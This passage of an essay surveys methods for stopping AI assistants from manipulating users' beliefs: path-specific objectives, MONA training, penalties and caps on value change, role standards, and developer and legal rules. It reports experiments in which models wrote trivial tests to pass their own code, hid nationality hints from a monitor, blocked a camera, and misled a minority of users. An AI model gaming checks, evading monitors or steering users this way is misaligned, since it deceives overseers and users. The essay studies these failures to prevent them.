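The assistant no longer has a reason to show the film or to hold the frank discussion, because the formula gives no credit for changing Ada's mind by any method. Designers could restore the credit for discussion by treating only some of her beliefs as delicate, but they would have to decide which ones.

The method also removes the motive for lock-in. If a town meeting would have turned Ada towards car parks anyway, the default course already includes that change, so the assistant gains nothing by keeping her at home. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses such diagrams to define intention. An agent intentionally causes an outcome, under this definition, only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Once designers have cut the chain, the assistant may still change Ada's beliefs, but not intentionally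 in this sense.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short path, and the robot can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay where he is, so it takes the long path. If it makes random moves a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushes him in by accident and then takes the short path. Similarly, an assistant that had accidentally won Ada over to car parks would go on to build one. The objective lets an agent respond to the world as it is, but also lets it benefit from changes it caused by accident.

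The method removes the system's motive to change people's beliefs, but the system may still change them by accident. The method is therefore enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut however much someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people meet influences from many directions. But they say this could fail if the items a user finds most interesting happen to be the ones that would radicalise her.

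Their simulated news recommender shows such a failure. They assumed that users grow more interested in the topics they see. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. Ada's beliefs may be less stable than a newspaper reader's, since she talks to the same assistant every day.

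Designers also have to estimate Z(x₀), the course Ada's beliefs would have taken. They can simulate a default policy, use a rule for how beliefs usually develop, or assume her beliefs stay as they are now. The last option is easiest, but it leaves out any change the town meeting would have caused. Farquhar and colleagues concede that experiments alone generally can't reveal these effects over more than one step, so designers need further assumptions or a good simulation. They also need to observe at least part of what Ada believes.

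### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The drip of news items works because training rewards an item sent in January for the verdict Ada gives in December. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, break that connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the act a that has the largest value of

r(s, a) + the expected rewards of all later steps,

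where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for doing a in situation s. MONA replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the act will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the act leads to. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that the overseer can recognize as useful.

This corrects a fault of purely short-sighted systems, which show clickbait to a trusting reader because she scores it at 3 and news at 2. If an overseer predicts that her disillusionment will lower tomorrow's score by 2, clickbait gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the system shows her news. With Ada's assistant, the reward for each item in the drip would depend only on what the overseer thought of it that morning. The assistant would learn to run a year-long campaign only if the overseer approved of each step.

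Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks that they designed to make cheating pay.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write a program that passes them | Correct but trivial tests, and bad programs that pass them | Lower measured scores, but better programs when judged by separate tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version | Hints of nationality in the tone of the summary, which then affect the decision | Decisions that don't depend on nationality |
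| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | With a long enough horizon, blocks the camera's view and pushes in both blocks | Pushes in one block |

The first two tasks used a language model and had two steps each. In the loan task, the applicant's nationality matched the correct decision every time, while their cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learnt to describe the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality. The model trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

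A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the results were much the same when the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment shows that ordinary training can make one step secretly serve a later one, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring causes the secrecy.

None of the three tasks involves a person whose beliefs change. The programming task comes closest to Ada's case, because the model writes the standard that its later work has to meet. An easy standard makes the later work easy too, but MONA does not reward the model for that.

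A variant of the loan task shows why approval must not depend on outcomes. The researchers based approval of a summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it, and the model again learnt to hint at nationality, this time to inform the copy. An overseer of Ada's assistant therefore can't base approval of January's items on how satisfied Ada is in December, though that would be the most natural way to judge them.

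A more serious gap is that MONA does not prevent manipulation within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the system still has an incentive to control the current reward and the current approval. It could convince the overseer that an act will turn out well, or flatter a user in a single reply. If a step covers a whole conversation, it is long enough to change someone's mind, since Hackenburg and colleagues' AI shifted people's views in a median of 14 minutes. Designers can shorten each step until the overseer can judge it accurately, and it would help if the overseer were someone other than Ada.

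The other drawback is weaker performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would have disapproved of that move, so a system trained with MONA would probably not have learnt it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, for which they think better monitoring is enough. They also warn that it removes only the incentive for long-term schemes that comes from training. A model may have picked up such schemes elsewhere, for example from the text it learnt to imitate.

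### Charging for change, or capping it

Max Harms's stopgap, mentioned earlier, penalises an AI for changing a person's values. In the notation used for Ada, such a rule might subtract

λ × d(b, b₀)

from the score of each outcome, where b is what she ends up believing, b₀ is what she would have believed under inaction, d measures the distance between them, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Both this penalty and the path-specific objective compare Ada with an Ada whom the assistant left alone, but they treat changes in her beliefs differently. Suppose the assistant builds the museum, and Ada walks round it and comes to care far more about sculpture than she otherwise would have. The path-specific score ignores this change, while the penalty lowers the assistant's score for it. The assistant can avoid the penalty by steering her away from the sculpture room or sending her articles that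 cool her enthusiasm. A large enough penalty would therefore give the assistant the new aim of keeping her beliefs where they would have been without its influence.

Harms admits that his rule would discourage conversations people would be glad to have had, such as one about the history of philosophy. Kanwal and Tran allow some change and limit the amount. They write θ for the person's preferences and π₀ for the baseline policy, and measure how far a policy π has moved her at time t by

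Δ(t) = d(average θ at t under π, average θ at t under π₀).

They then set two limits:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and

Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

The first is a budget for the whole period, and they intend the second to stop change from happening too fast.

Both formulas have odd results. Put Ada's views on a scale from 0 (museum) to 10 (car park), and suppose she would stay at 2 all year without the assistant. Let the budget B be 300 and the daily limit δ be 3. A teacher who permanently moves her by one point on the first day uses 365 and exceeds the budget. An assistant that moves her by three points on the last day, just before she gives her verdict, uses only 3. The budget therefore penalises lasting education more heavily than last-minute persuasion.

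The daily limit restricts how far Ada may be from the baseline on any given day, not how fast she gets there. The assistant can move her the full three points overnight but may never move her four, however slowly. To slow the change down, the rule would have to limit how much the distance grows from one day to the next. The formula also compares averages, so an act equally likely to push her to 4 or to 0 would leave the average at 2 and count as no change.

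Better formulas could fix these faults, but the assistant would still look for the change within the cap that best serves its objective. A cap therefore makes sense mainly where designers are confident that small changes do little harm.

Both rules also depend on the baseline they compare the person with. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if someone's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, for example because of addiction. A system that kept the person close to that baseline would help preserve the harmful pattern. Kanwal and Tran's separate rule on accuracy requires that the expected error in each belief that shapes someone's preferences never rises from one step to the next, so it could stop a teacher from starting with a useful simplification.

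### Explaining a hard truth

These rules all discourage the assistant from trying to bring about a particular state of Ada's mind. Byrnes objects that an AI with no such aim would be a poor teacher. He most wants a very capable AI to discover important truths that people have missed and explain them. A good explainer wants his listener to understand, so he notices where she is lost, works out what she has misunderstood and tries another example. Byrnes expects an AI that didn't care whether people understood to give explanations that are shoddy or impossible to follow.

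Suppose a survey shows that the museum's foundations would pollute the town's water. If the assistant gets no credit for Ada understanding this, it has no reason to explain the finding clearly rather than leave it in an appendix. But if it aims for her to understand it, it is aiming at a belief that will probably change what she wants to build. Byrnes concludes that designers can't simply forbid an AI to optimise for what people end up believing.

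One reply is to let the assistant aim at some of people's beliefs but not others. It may try to make Ada understand the survey, but not to bring her to a particular verdict on the plot. Its message affects her understanding, which affects her verdict, but only her understanding counts towards its score. Suppose either of two explanations would leave her able to answer nine out of ten questions about the survey, but she has a 70 per cent chance of favouring the car park after the first and a 40 per cent chance after the second. An assistant scored on her answers has no reason to prefer either explanation, whereas one scored on her verdict would pick the explanation more likely to produce the verdict that scores higher.

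This distinction seems right, and it answers the objection in cases where someone can test understanding independently. But the assistant's influence won't be neutral. If photographs of traffic jams make any explanation slightly easier to follow, the assistant will use them every time, and Ada may gradually come to favour car parks even though nothing in the objective rewards that. Whoever writes the ten questions also has a good deal of influence over what she thinks about.

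The reply is weakest in the case Byrnes cares about most, where the AI has discovered something that no person knows, so nobody can mark the test. An AI with a mistaken theory would count Ada as understanding it once she accepted it, much as a sincere conspiracy theorist would. Examiners could instead ask her to state the best objections to the theory, or to predict the result of an experiment they can check. Those tests work for a theory about groundwater but less well for a claim about what matters. Understanding why it is bad for old people to be stranded at home may partly consist in being moved by it, which would make understanding the claim hard to separate from agreeing with it. But people can often state the case for a view they reject, so examiners could still ask Ada to state the case for the claim.

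### The standards of a role

Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems should aim to meet the standards appropriate to their social role, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. On their account, a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. It remains unsure what the person values and doesn't assume that her preferences about one thing carry over to another. It puts her values ahead of a passing request, and lets those values grow without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help her harm someone.

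This ideal includes a rule for hard choices. If Ada can't decide between a museum and a youth club because each is valuable in a different way, a good assistant helps her make an informed choice and stays agnostic about which is better. This is close to aiming at her understanding rather than at a verdict. The assistant can still tell her bluntly about the polluted water, since a fact can be clear even when the choice is hard. But the assistant has to judge which choices are hard, and it might not recognise one if it is sure of its own answer.

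Tan and colleagues argue that current training already follows this approach to some extent. The people who rate a chatbot's replies usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would want it in their own lives, so their ratings are evidence about a standard. An assistant that met such a standard would have no reason to make Ada easier to please, because it would not be trying to increase her satisfaction.

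Roles also help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. A personal trainer's job includes nudging a tired client to exercise, but converting readers to conspiracy theories isn't part of a news feed's job. Roles don't fully settle Diana's case, since even a trainer can push too hard, but they give designers something to consider besides her scores.

This approach is less precise than designers wanted. "Don't manipulate her" is now part of the standard, so they still need to define manipulation or find people who can recognise it. If they train the assistant on raters' judgements of good assistance, it can gain by influencing the raters' beliefs instead. Designers also face the choice between a fixed and a shifting reading again, because the standard could be what people expect of an assistant today or whatever they come to expect after years of using one. A shifting standard would be harder to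 exploit than Ada's own beliefs, since the assistant would usually have to change many people's minds, and some of them would probably notice and object.

Tan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, with different standards for different systems. They warn against averaging everyone's judgements, because a majority may overlook a harm that falls on a few, and they suggest giving more weight to those most at risk. This matters particularly for manipulation because, in Williams and colleagues' simulations, the model learnt to mislead users who made up only 2 per cent of the population, and the other 98 per cent would have had no complaint.

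### What developers and the law forbid

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. They may appeal to someone's emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. Anthropic also gives them a test. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

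The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as ways of steering.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances.

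If a model pushed an aim of its own by mentioning only the museums that went bankrupt, as the salesman did, it would break both companies' rules. The drip is harder to classify. It probably fails Anthropic's test, since the assistant's method would look bad if Ada learnt of it. Whether it breaks OpenAI's rule depends on what counts as the model's own agenda, because on the shifting reading the assistant is trying to give Ada what she believes is good. Article 5 would probably not apply, since getting a car park instead of a museum is hardly a significant harm to the town. The ban also concerns people's decisions, so it wouldn't cover a change in Ada's values that she never acted on.

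A law of this kind gives companies a reason to prevent the worst cases, but it doesn't change what a system's objective rewards. A developer's written standard can change that if people or other models grade replies against it during training. But a grader who sees one reply at a time would probably miss a system that gradually shifts someone's beliefs through a news item each morning, because each item is accurate and looks harmless by itself.
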